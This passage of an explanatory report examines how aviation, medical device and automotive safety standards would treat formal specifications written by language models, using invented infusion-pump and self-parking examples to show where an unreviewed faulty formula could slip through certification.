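Even ordinary formal methods tools have rarely been qualified, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. For that reason, the agency funded a study between 2014 and 2016 that simulated the process for two of them, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. The developer of a language model also could not complete qualification once for every customer. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that a tool sold independently of any project is only "qualifiable", because a manufacturer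 can meet some of the objectives only within its own project.

### If nobody reviews the output

Suppose a manufacturer has a language model translate 20 requirements into formulas, proves that the software satisfies them all, and cancels the corresponding tests without anyone reading the formulas. It would fall short of these rules because it hasn't shown that the formulas are conservative and has relied on an unqualified tool to justify skipping work.

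The manufacturer could run automated checks on the formulas and offer the results as the "analysis" that DO-333 allows. It might be possible to qualify a solver, but a solver can't compare the formulas with the English requirements. An LLM judge can, but qualifying it raises the same difficulties as qualifying the model that wrote the formulas.

If the regulator rejected the analysis, the manufacturer would lose the credit for its proofs and have to run the tests it had hoped to avoid. It could still use the model and the proofs to look for bugs.

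### What regulators have said about AI tools

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same reasoning to AI in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators. EASA (2026) proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Under this proposal, an organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

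Tiered review, as an alternative to compulsory review, leaves some formulas unread. It therefore would not satisfy the word "fully" in EASA's test, and the model would need qualification for at least those formulas. The agency's emphasis on risk might allow light qualification where a wrong formula could do little harm. The word "independently" makes the test stricter than the 2022 checklist, which has no question about independence for formalisation.

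The paper sets out an approach for discussion among regulators and doesn't mention formal specifications. EASA's more detailed work concerns AI that flies or helps to fly the aircraft. In November 2025, it proposed rules on trustworthy AI that cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the agency left generative AI for a later extension. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, with comments due by 12 August.

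A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering standards body, is writing a separate aviation standard on AI, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. In the United States, the FAA accepts DO-178C through advisory circular AC 20-115D, which LDRA says also reinforces the role of DO-330. An American manufacturer wanting to use a language model would therefore start from the existing rules for tools.

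EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The warning is about people who oversee AI in operation, but it applies equally to reviewers whose approval would exempt a tool from qualification. The first expert review of VeriContest, for example, missed many faults.

### How much practice stands behind the rules

Manufacturers used formal methods on aircraft before DO-333 existed. Moy reports that Lockheed Martin used SPARK in 1997 for control software on the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and that Airbus replaced some unit tests on the A380 airliner with proofs in 2002. Joyce says that persuading the authorities to accept formal methods on the A380 was apparently not trivial, and lists that experience as one reason for writing DO-333.

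According to Moy, five years after DO-333 was adopted, no certification project had publicly acknowledged using it. Moy blamed this mainly on the lack of agreement about how to apply it. Projects may have used it without saying so, and the situation may have changed since 2017. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* was meant to help by applying theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to an example flight guidance system, but it was an illustration, not a complete certification effort. Aviation therefore offers a carefully written precedent but little public evidence of how regulators judge a translated requirement in practice.

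The rules apply to autonomous aircraft only where an authority requires them. EASA's guidance on operations with a remote or absent human user is still a draft. An authority could require DO-178C and DO-333 for a pilotless airliner but approve a small survey drone by another route. The drone's manufacturer might then never have to show that its formulas are conservative.

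## Standards for medical devices

The rules for medical devices mostly govern how a manufacturer works: which tasks it completes, what it records and who signs the records. Most of these requirements are in three international standards: ISO 13485 for quality management systems, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for the software life cycle. None of them requires a formal specification, or requires a formal methods expert to read one if the manufacturer chooses to use it. The rules also have no equivalent of aviation's requirement for a conservative representation.

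| Standard | Check that could cover a generated formula | Who must do it | Must they be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Verification of software requirements | Anyone the manufacturer chooses | No |
| ISO 14971 | Verification that each risk control works | People competent for the task | No |
| ISO 13485 | Design review | Staff concerned with that stage, plus other specialists | Not explicitly |

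A fourth standard, IEC 60601-1 on the safety of medical electrical equipment, does require the person in charge of validating a programmable system to be independent of the team that designed it. But this rule concerns tests of the whole device, and the person could do the job without reading a formal specification.

### Checking requirements under IEC 62304

IEC 62304 divides software into three classes by the harm it could do. Class A software can cause no injury, Class B can cause non-serious injury, and Class C can cause death or serious injury (MathWorks, *IEC 62304*). Mashkoor and Biro (2017), in *Towards the Trustworthy Development of Active Medical Devices*, put dialysis machines in Class C. The software that stops an infusion pump would normally be in Class C too, because an air embolism can kill.

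A manufacturer can't claim a lower class by arguing that its software rarely fails. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, quotes the rule that the probability of a software failure "shall be assumed to be 1" for this purpose. But protection outside the software could lower the class, such as a separate circuit that cuts power to the motor when it detects air.

Clause 5.2.6 of IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to verify their software requirements, and OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents* lists it for all three software safety classes. The software requirements must implement the system requirements, including those that control risks. They must not be ambiguous or contradict one another, and engineers must be able to test them and trace them to a source.

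The pump formula with the extra "∧ alarm" would meet nearly all of these conditions. It is unambiguous, contradicts nothing, and has an obvious source, but it doesn't implement the requirement to stop for air. A checklist from Siemens has separate boxes for ambiguity and contradiction, and an engineer could honestly tick both.

OpenRegulatory's *Checklist Software Requirements Review* describes itself as "pretty much the bare minimum" for complying with the standard. Its questions include whether the requirements are complete, understandable, and traceable to a design input or a risk control. A formula can be traceable to an English sentence and still differ from it in meaning. The question about understandability may be more useful, since a formula that nobody at the company can read is hard to call understandable.

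Clause 5.2.6 covers the formula only if the manufacturer treats it as a software requirement. If the English sentence remains the requirement and the formula is only an input to the verifier, the clause covers only the sentence.

Manufacturers can also choose who does the checking. *Medical device software* (IEC, 2015, introduction), the current edition of IEC 62304, requires only that each task be complete and doesn't specify which part of the organisation performs it. The engineer who prompted the model could therefore be the only person who verifies the formula.

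However, IEC 62304 requires system testing in all three safety classes, and the tests must cover every software requirement. A proof about the pump can add to these tests but can't replace them, whereas aviation allows manufacturers to drop the corresponding tests. A wrong formula is therefore less dangerous here than in an aircraft project that has dropped them.

A second edition of IEC 62304 has been in preparation for years. A draft failed to win approval in 2018, and a 2019 draft, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Health software*, did not lead to a new edition either. The committee then received almost 1,500 comments on a 2025 draft. In July 2026, the Johner Institute expected a final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2 Medical Software Changes* reports that the July 2026 working draft has an annex of guidance on AI, with no new mandatory requirements.

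The plan for the new edition ties the strictness of a company's methods to risk. Its examples of design review range from pair programming (two people writing code together) to "formal review methods". "Formal" here means structured and documented, so even the strictest reviews might not involve anyone who can read logic.

### Specification errors as a source of risk

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), a technical report on applying an earlier edition of ISO 14971 to software, describes two kinds of mistake that can lead to harm. Engineers may specify the software wrongly, so that it responds to some input in a way nobody foresaw, or they may code it wrongly. A formula that does not faithfully express the intended requirement is a mistake of the first kind.

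The report advises manufacturers to judge most software risks by the severity of the harm alone, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a software fault. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer couldn't dismiss the risk from an air-in-line formula that nobody has read by citing the model's low average error rate. The report doesn't directly address the model, because it excludes software development tools.

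OpenRegulatory's *ISO 14971:2019 Mapping of Requirements to Documents* lists a clause on competence in the current edition of ISO 14971. The clause requires people who carry out risk management tasks to have suitable education, training, skills and experience. A manufacturer would struggle to show that a nurse with no training in logic was competent to approve a raw formula. But it could avoid the problem by not assigning the task to anyone, because ISO 14971 does not specifically require manufacturers to check a translation into logic.

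The US quality rules do not require manufacturers to use ISO 14971. Keisha Thomas of the FDA said at a public meeting in January that they may use any appropriately validated risk management process (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation*, meeting transcript, 2026). A company that follows IEC 62304 must still use ISO 14971, because IEC 62304 requires it.

### The loss of the independent reviewer in the United States

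Until February 2026, US rules did require some independence. Under a regulation known as 21 CFR 820.30(e), each design review had to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. This applied to infusion pumps, which *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) places in Class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes for devices. (These are separate from the software classes in IEC 62304.)

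On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality rules with ISO 13485. Commenters had noticed that the proposal omitted the independent reviewer, which the FDA confirmed in *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). Clause 7.3.5 of ISO 13485 instead requires design reviews to include representatives of the functions concerned with that stage, along with "other specialist personnel". The FDA still called independent review an "important contribution", but wanted companies to be free to balance it against their other staffing needs. It also acknowledged that small manufacturers may not have as wide a range of disciplines as large ones.

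At the January meeting, Tonya Wilbon of the FDA repeated that the clause "does not explicitly require independent reviewers" and added that the agency expects manufacturers to include people who can provide "meaningful oversight". An inspector could cite that expectation if the only reviewer was the engineer who had prompted the model, but it would be harder to enforce than an explicit rule.

The old rule probably gave little protection against a bad formula anyway, because the independent reviewer could be a colleague and didn't have to know temporal logic. Both the old and new rules also call for specialists, which may matter more. A company that relies on a formal proof could hardly argue that formal methods are irrelevant to the review, although it still decides which specialists to invite.

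*Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, illustrates the ISO 13485 process with a device that has to be portable. Engineers first specify its weight as 3 lb ± 1 kg, then notice the mismatched units and change this to 3 lb ± 1 lb. The device weighs 3.2 lb, so it meets the specification. But the review team realises that lifeguards will carry it at the beach with other equipment, and adds a requirement that it fit in an emergency bag. A type checker that tracked units could have found the mismatch, but finding the missing requirement needed someone to think about how people would use the device, as a domain expert would.

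The amount of checking that the pump formula receives depends partly on how the manufacturer files it under ISO 13485:

- **Design input:** Inputs have to be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and possible to verify or validate.
- **Design output:** Outputs have to meet the inputs, so the manufacturer must verify that the formula agrees with the English requirement.
- **Acceptance criterion in a verification plan:** The manufacturer must document the criterion, but has no specific duty to compare it with the requirement.

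The last of these would give the formula the least protection, but an engineer might naturally choose it because the formula is a test that the code has to pass.

Inputs and outputs also need approval, which the FDA interprets as a signature and a date. The signature gives supporters of mandatory review the named person they want, but it doesn't prove that this person understood the formula.

### Tools, and AI inside or outside the device

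ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems, in proportion to the risk. This rule arguably covers a language model that writes specifications for design verification. Unlike the aviation standards, ISO 13485 has no numbered qualification levels, and it doesn't explicitly exempt tools whose output somebody checks in full. But having an expert read every formula would reduce the risk from the model's mistakes, so the manufacturer could justify a lighter validation.

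For software in Classes B and C, IEC 62304 also requires control over tools, settings and other supporting items that could affect the device's software. A manufacturer should therefore record which version of the model produced each formula, and with what prompt. The version would be difficult to record for an online model that its developer updates without notice.

The FDA finalised guidance in September 2025 on software used in production and quality systems. The guidance doesn't cover the verification of a device's own software, but it recommends more rigorous checks where a software failure could foreseeably compromise patient safety. A manufacturer could sensibly apply that principle to a language model that writes specifications. The model would seem to need the stricter checks if a weak specification could hide a defect in a pump. The guidance has no rule about who should review the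 specification.

Most of the newer medical guidance on AI concerns AI inside the device. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers devices with AI-enabled functions, and DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) is a draft standard for testing such devices. A pump that used machine learning to choose a dose would count as AI-enabled even if people had written every formula in its specification by hand, but neither document would apply to a pump that runs conventional code just because Claude wrote its specification.

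### Where regulators expect a safety case

Most device manufacturers don't have to write a safety case. Infusion pumps are the main exception in the United States, because the FDA's 2014 guidance recommends that manufacturers include one when they apply to sell a new or significantly changed pump. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignored it would need another way to persuade the FDA.

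Several documents explain how to write a safety case, but they don't settle whether an unread formula is good enough evidence. AAMI, an American association that develops device standards, revised its guide, TIR38, in 2019. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, revised in 2022, describes the structure of assurance cases for systems of any kind. The IEC report on software risk has an annex on safety cases, but the annex is informative, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

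The FDA's framework comes closer to settling the question, because it requires a safety case's argument to explain why the evidence is adequate. If nobody reviewed the formula, the manufacturer would need other evidence that the formula matched the requirement, such as test histories that a nurse had labelled. An FDA reviewer could reasonably reject a case that offered none.

The pump would also need more software documentation. According to Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?*, the FDA requires Enhanced Documentation when a software flaw could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. The FDA assesses that risk before considering any risk controls. A hardware cut-off might therefore lower the pump's IEC 62304 class without reducing the documentation the FDA expects.

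### Notified bodies in the European Union

In the EU, an infusion pump needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. It lets them choose their methods.

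IEC 62304 is the usual benchmark for the state of the art, but its legal standing depends on whether it is harmonised, meaning formally listed by the EU. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* calls IEC 62304 harmonised. The Johner Institute notes that the current 2015 version is not harmonised, but still regards it as the state of the art.

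*Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software* describes an external audit of a prediction model that a hospital had built without using IEC 62304. The auditor therefore asked about the software's validation, but admitted that few standards were harmonised under the new regulation and concluded that the technical file was a good basis. This was only one audit, and the in-house software had no formal specification. It suggests that when a developer has not followed a standard, an auditor may ask questions without necessarily refusing approval.

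Notified bodies don't appear to have published a position on specifications written by language models. They are separate from the manufacturer, so they could provide the independence that ISO 13485 leaves optional. But they mainly audit the manufacturer's processes and, for devices like infusion pumps, may examine the technical documentation of only one representative product in a group. A notified body could therefore approve a pump without examining its formal specification.

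### Are formal methods "regularly enforced"?

Beg and colleagues write, without citing a source, that the use of formal methods is "regularly enforced" in safety-critical fields, including medical devices. But in their introduction, they describe the difficulty of writing and maintaining formal specifications as a consistent obstacle to industrial adoption, which is evidence against that claim.

The standards don't support the claim either. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, which describes applying the European version of IEC 62304 to a radiotherapy unit, notes that the standard doesn't require manufacturers to use a specific development model. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026) argues that formal verification would suit medical regulation because it leaves a clear record of what engineers checked and why. But it reports that most companies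 now rely on testing, and it treats formal verification as something they have yet to adopt.

The best support for the word "enforced" comes from IEC 61508-3, a general standard for software in safety-related electronic systems. Mashkoor and Biro point out that it "highly recommends" formal methods at higher safety integrity levels, which apply to systems that must reduce risk the most. But a manufacturer can justify using another method, and IEC 61508 doesn't apply to medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series.

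Researchers have used formal methods on medical devices. Mashkoor and Biro cite earlier work on cardiac products and infusion pumps, and *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* examines the T34, a syringe pump common in ambulatory care. This work shows that formal methods can be useful, but regulators did not require it.

Regulators require manufacturers to verify their software, and a formal proof can be part of the evidence. The proof is voluntary, so a manufacturer that found compulsory review too expensive could drop the proof and still comply through testing, as critics of such review fear.

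Beg and colleagues nevertheless reviewed their own generated specifications. In their first experiments, on a small program that classifies triangles, at least one author with formal methods expertise checked whether every specification was complete and matched the intended behaviour. The reviewers belonged to the research team, so the review was not very independent.

### Taking the pump formula through the rules

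Suppose a language model translates the air-in-line requirement into a formula and mistakenly adds "∧ alarm" to the trigger. The same model writes the control software with the same misreading, so the pump stops for air only when its alarm is sounding. The verifier accepts the software because it satisfies the formula, which nobody at the company has read.

1. **Risk analysis.** The team identifies air in the line as a hazard and decides that the pump must stop when it detects air. The formula doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to catch.
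2. **Requirements.** The English requirement passes the check under IEC 62304. If the company has also filed the formula as a software requirement, it must verify that too, and leaving it unread would break the standard. If the formula is only an acceptance criterion, the company can move on.
3. **The tool.** An auditor could ask how the company knows that the model's formulas are right. A company with no validation records would have a problem, but the auditor might not ask about this particular tool.
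4. **Design review.** The reviewers see a sensible English requirement and a successful proof. A formal methods specialist might ask to see the formula, but the company may not have invited one.
5. **Testing.** Engineers put air in the line and confirm that the pump stops. As long as the alarm works, the pump passes no matter how often they repeat the test. They would find the fault by disabling the alarm and introducing air at the same time, but they may test those two failures separately.
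6. **Validation.** Nurses try production pumps under realistic conditions. The alarms work, so the pumps stop as expected.
7. **Regulatory review.** An FDA reviewer reads the safety case and can ask why the proof supports the claim that the pump stops for air. A European notified body could ask the same question if it examined this pump's documentation.

No step is certain to stop the unreviewed formula. Only requirements verification explicitly requires a check that clearly applies to it, and even that depends on how the company has filed the formula. The FDA's review of the safety case is probably the next most likely step to stop it, because reviewers should be able to see that the argument doesn't link the formula to the requirement. Testing could expose the defective pump, but engineers might then fix the software and leave the formula unchanged, since the corrected pump would still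 satisfy it.

The company would face these checks again if it regenerated the specification for a software update. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to review design changes, verify or validate them as appropriate, and approve them before putting them into effect. But if the company regards the formula as part of its test equipment and the pump's design hasn't changed, it may not treat a new formula as a design change.

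## Standards for road vehicles and other autonomous systems

Carmakers use ISO 26262 to manage the safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The current edition dates from 2018, before language models could write usable specifications, and it has no special rule for machine-written ones. But its rules about who checks safety work and when a company can rely on a software tool affect how carmakers can use these specifications.

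Engineers first rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Suppose a carmaker adopts this invented requirement for a car that parks itself:

*When the car detects an object in its path, it stops within 1 second and stays stopped until the path is clear.*

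A reasonable translation has the same shape as the pump formula:

`G(object → F[0,1](stopped ∧ (stopped W clear)))`

But the examples in the carmaker's documents all show cars driving into a space nose first, and the language model adds a condition:

`G((object ∧ forward) → F[0,1](stopped ∧ (stopped W clear)))`

A car that ignores everything behind it while reversing satisfies this formula.

### Who checks the safety work

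ISO 26262 calls its independent checks "confirmation measures". 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an engineering guide, describes three kinds:

- A confirmation review examines an important document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, to see whether it meets the standard.
- A functional safety audit examines whether the company followed the processes it had planned.
- A functional safety assessment judges whether the product is actually safe enough, and can draw on the results of the reviews and audits.

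Each check has a grade of independence, which rises with the ASIL.

| Grade | Is the check compulsory? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, but recommended | Anyone except the author |
| I1 | Yes | Anyone except the author |
| I2 | Yes | Someone from another team, with a different direct manager |
| I3 | Yes | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the work |

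I2 and I3 are stricter than aviation's rule, which lets the checker report to the same manager as the developer. The greater separation could help here, because someone from another department is less likely to share the parking team's assumption that a car enters the space nose first.

That person would first have to see the formula. A confirmation reviewer checks whether the safety case is correct, complete and consistent, judged against the requirements of ISO 26262. The reviewer could object that the safety case never explains why the formula matches the English, but wouldn't have to compare the two.

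Someone is more likely to read the formula in an ordinary verification review. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, lists reviews of the software safety requirements as evidence for a functional safety assessment. A carmaker that files the formula as a software safety requirement therefore has to review it. But the grades I0 to I3 apply to confirmation measures, so they don't determine who does this review. As with medical devices, the formula may get less attention if the company files it in a test plan.

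The grades don't measure skill, either. An assessor from another organisation could meet I3 without ever having read temporal logic. ISO 26262 calls for people to be competent for their work, but doesn't list formal methods among the things an assessor must know.

### Working out the tool confidence level

The rule on tools puts more pressure on a carmaker to have somebody read the formulas. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* summarises the two ratings that the rule starts with. Tool impact (TI) rates whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. It is TI1 if the company can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) rates confidence that the company will prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. TD1 is high confidence, TD2 is medium, and TD3 covers everything else.

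Together, the ratings determine a tool confidence level (TCL). According to itemis' *Tool qualification*, a tool rated TI1 or TD1 is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. A tool rated TI2 is at TCL2 if it is also rated TD2, or at TCL3 if it is rated TD3, and the company must qualify it in both cases.

A language model that writes specifications is TI2, because the condition "∧ forward" can let a defective car pass verification. Reviewing the model's output doesn't change this rating, but it can change the TD rating:

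| What happens to the model's formulas | Impact | Detection | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They go through a parser and then to the verifier | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Required, with the most rigour |
| They also pass automated checks that caught most planted faults | TI2 | Arguably TD2 | TCL2 | Required |
| An expert compares each one with its requirement, and caught nearly all planted faults | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | Not required |

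The verifier doesn't count as a way of detecting the model's mistakes, because its input doesn't include the English requirement. Tests of the finished car can count if engineers derive them from the English requirement and include a case with an obstacle behind a reversing car. Tests generated from the formula don't count, because they omit the same case the formula does.

These definitions don't quantify "high" confidence, so the company has to argue for its rating. The first expert review of VeriContest's specifications caught only about a third of the known faults, so an assessor who knew this could reasonably refuse TD1 to a company whose expert simply reads the formulas. The model would then need qualification despite the expert's review. But a domain expert who judges example histories could in principle justify TD1, because the rating depends on catching errors, not on the checker's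 profession.

If the company does have to qualify the model, itemis lists four methods. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each one depends on the ASIL.

- The company can point to a documented history of successful use. A model released a few months ago has little history, and its developer may withdraw it before it has much more.
- The company can evaluate how the tool was developed, but for a commercial language model it would need the developer's help.
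- It can validate the tool with tests based on its intended use, for example by having experts judge several hundred translations of similar requirements.
- It can choose a tool whose developer followed a safety standard. That is a realistic option for a compiler, but hardly for a general-purpose language model.

Validation is the only one of these that a carmaker could do largely on its own.

The names of the levels cause confusion. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, describes it as low. Both are right, because Siemens means the confidence the company already has in the process around the tool, and Bagnara means the confidence needed in the tool itself. Validas, which sells qualification services, warns that TCL1 means the company shouldn't trust the tool and must check everything it produces,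 so it isn't a better grade.

Having an expert review every generated formula can be expensive. If a carmaker had 5,000 formulas and the expert spent ten minutes on each (both figures are invented), the review would take about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. Validas points out that qualifying a tool can cost less than checking all its output by hand. For 20 formulas, though, the review would take only an afternoon, and qualifying the tool would make little sense.

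### NVIDIA's AI requirements reviewer

At an ELISA project workshop in June 2026, two NVIDIA engineers showed how a company might apply this rule to a language model. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a tool that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for cars. The tool checks whether engineers have broken each requirement down properly, and whether the requirements are correct, complete and consistent with one another.

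They built it because comparing every pair of requirements and other documents by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. Thousands of these items produce tens of millions of pairs that might conflict (5,000 items make about 12.5 million pairs).

The tool flags possible problems in requirements but can't edit them, and an engineer decides how to respond. Its designers divided its operation into eight phases and analysed what could go wrong in each. Language models dominate only one phase, but that is the phase where the tool could wrongly pass a faulty requirement, and engineers might then find the fault late or not at all. The designers therefore prefer false alarms to missed faults. They also list automation bias as a danger.

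The team rated the tool TI2, because it could hide an error, and TD1, because engineers have several ways to catch its mistakes, including checks on its input and output, rules for how people use it, and later stages of development. The expected result was TCL1, which requires no tool qualification. The team assessed its own tool, and the slides don't include how many faults it finds.

The team also ruled that the tool "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate. The safety argument can cite a human review supported by the tool's analysis. This restriction helps justify the lenient rating. If NVIDIA stopped having people review the requirements, it would have much less reason to claim high confidence that somebody would catch the tool's mistakes, and the tool could be rated TCL2 or TCL3.

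A tool of this kind could review generated formulas in the same supporting role, but the rating would not apply to a model that writes them. Di Miscio and Saracino consider generation riskier than review and want to introduce it only after the reviewing tools have become "boringly reliable".

### UL 4600 and IEC 61508

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, focuses on the safety case. The developer must support its claims with arguments and evidence, and the standard calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. It also includes long lists of "prompt elements", which are hazards, weaknesses and other matters for the developer to consider.

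According to the scope published by ANSI, the American standards institute, UL 4600's requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and its lists of prompts are not exhaustive. A developer therefore can't excuse leaving a formula unread by saying that no prompt mentions one. An assessor could ask what reason there is to believe that the formula matches the requirement, much as an FDA reviewer could for a pump. But UL 4600 doesn't require the assessor to be skilled in formal methods or to read every formula.

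IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 developed, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4 and requires functional safety assessments at set stages of a system's life. The assessor must be more independent as the SIL rises, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that engineers on a training course mostly knew about the assessments but that the independence rules remain widely misunderstood.

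The first edition of IEC 61508 highly recommended that tools for SIL 2 and above be certified or have a good record in use, but it gave little guidance on how to certify them. The current edition, from 2010, classifies tools by how they can affect the final software. Tools in class T1 can't affect it. Those in T2 help with testing or verification and could miss a defect, while those in T3 contribute to the code and could introduce one.

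If engineers use the parking formula only to verify handwritten code, the language model resembles a T2 tool. If another program generates code from the formula, the model is closer to T3, because "∧ forward" would become part of the car's software. In either class, the company has to assess how far it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. This assessment of the tool doesn't by itself require anyone to read each formula. If the company treats the formula as a software requirement, the standard's separate rules on verifying such requirements would cover it.

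IEC 61508 also requires the people who do safety work and the people who assess it to be competent for their roles. It doesn't require every assessor to understand formal methods, but it recommends those methods at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4. A company that relied on a proof at one of those levels would therefore find it awkward to defend an assessor who couldn't read the theorem.

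### When the car does what the specification requires

A formula can be faithful to its requirement and still be dangerous. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, for instance because a sensor has limits or the specification omits a situation. The parking requirement allows one second for stopping. In that second, a car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 4 metres if it brakes evenly from the start, and up to 8 metres if it brakes at the last moment. A formal methods expert could approve the translation without considering whether a child might be standing 3 metres away. An assessor trained in ISO 21448 should consider that, but might not notice the "∧ forward" in the formula.

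ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI inside road vehicles. If a neural network detects objects, the word *object* in the formula means whatever the network detects, whether or not a child is there. According to Validas, the document concentrates on properties of data, such as whether it is accurate, complete and representative. If the training data contained few small children seen from behind a car, the network could miss one, and even a perfect proof about the stopping logic wouldn't help.

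Neither document requires vehicle assessors to know formal methods. Validas notes that both refer back to the tool confidence rule in ISO 26262 for the tools used to develop and check AI.

### Which laws require a safety case

These standards are voluntary for carmakers, but some countries are beginning to legally require a safety case for self-driving vehicles.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Is a safety case required? | Who examines it? |
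|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Agreed, not yet in force | Yes | The authority that approves the vehicle |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted as a template for national rules | Yes, where a country puts it into law | An assessor that the country designates |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force for certain uses | A "safety concept" with supporting arguments | The approval authority or its technical service |
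| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with detailed rules planned for 2027 | Left to the detailed rules | Left to the detailed rules |
| US federal rules | No safety rule for automated driving | No | Nobody |

The two UN texts have much the same technical content. A UN body adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where authorities approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which have to write their own rules to give it effect.

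The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, which is an organised set of processes for keeping the product safe (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that auditors will examine this system throughout the product's life, and that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

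The negotiators deliberately put less weight on fixed tests. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global technical regulation used a "safety assurance" approach instead of specified performance metrics. Meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail criteria. An authority applying such rules has good reason to ask how a formula relates to its requirement, but the public descriptions of the texts mention no duty to inspect every formula.

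According to the same records, the regulation sets competence requirements for the authority that grants an approval, but not for authorities in countries that accept it. Sandhu and colleagues note that a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in another without further approval. If the granting authority doesn't notice "∧ forward", no other authority has to repeat the review.

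Officials are still working out how assessment should operate. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a guidance document on the structure of the safety case and the evidence manufacturers should provide, which went to the November meeting of the UN's vehicle forum.

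### Spot checks in the European Union

The EU has binding rules for some fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to explain its safety concept and support it with a hazard analysis. This is close to a safety case, though it has a different name.

The approval authority uses "spot checks" to assess whether the safety concept's argument is understandable and logical, and whether the vehicle's functions implement it. If the safety concept relied on 200 formulas and one was faulty, an authority that checked ten at random would have a 5% chance of picking the faulty one, and might still miss the fault. It could do better by choosing the formulas that address the most serious hazards.

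Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and the forerunner of ISO 21448, and able to connect their work with cybersecurity. The regulation doesn't mention formal methods, but it requires the documents to show that the design benefited from expertise in every relevant field of automated driving. An assessor could use that clause to ask who on the project understood the logic, although the clause doesn't require that person to be independent.

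The manufacturer must also identify the design methods and tools it used for the software. A carmaker that used a language model to write specifications would probably have to disclose this, which would give an assessor a reason to ask who had checked them. The safety management system needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, and regular internal audits by people independent of the processes they examine. These audits check whether the company follows its processes, so a company could pass with a faulty specification if its process didn't require anyone to read it.

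The EU relies on physical tests as well as documents. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed tests for self-parking cars as part of lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type. Testers place the smallest object that the car must detect at various points along its route, including the middle of a parking space, and around the car before it sets off. A car that ignored objects behind it would probably fail if it had to reverse in one of these tests. This is better protection than the pump had, because testers can think of putting an obstacle behind a car without guessing the fault in the formula. As with the pump, though, engineers might repair the car and leave the formula unchanged.

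### Britain and the United States

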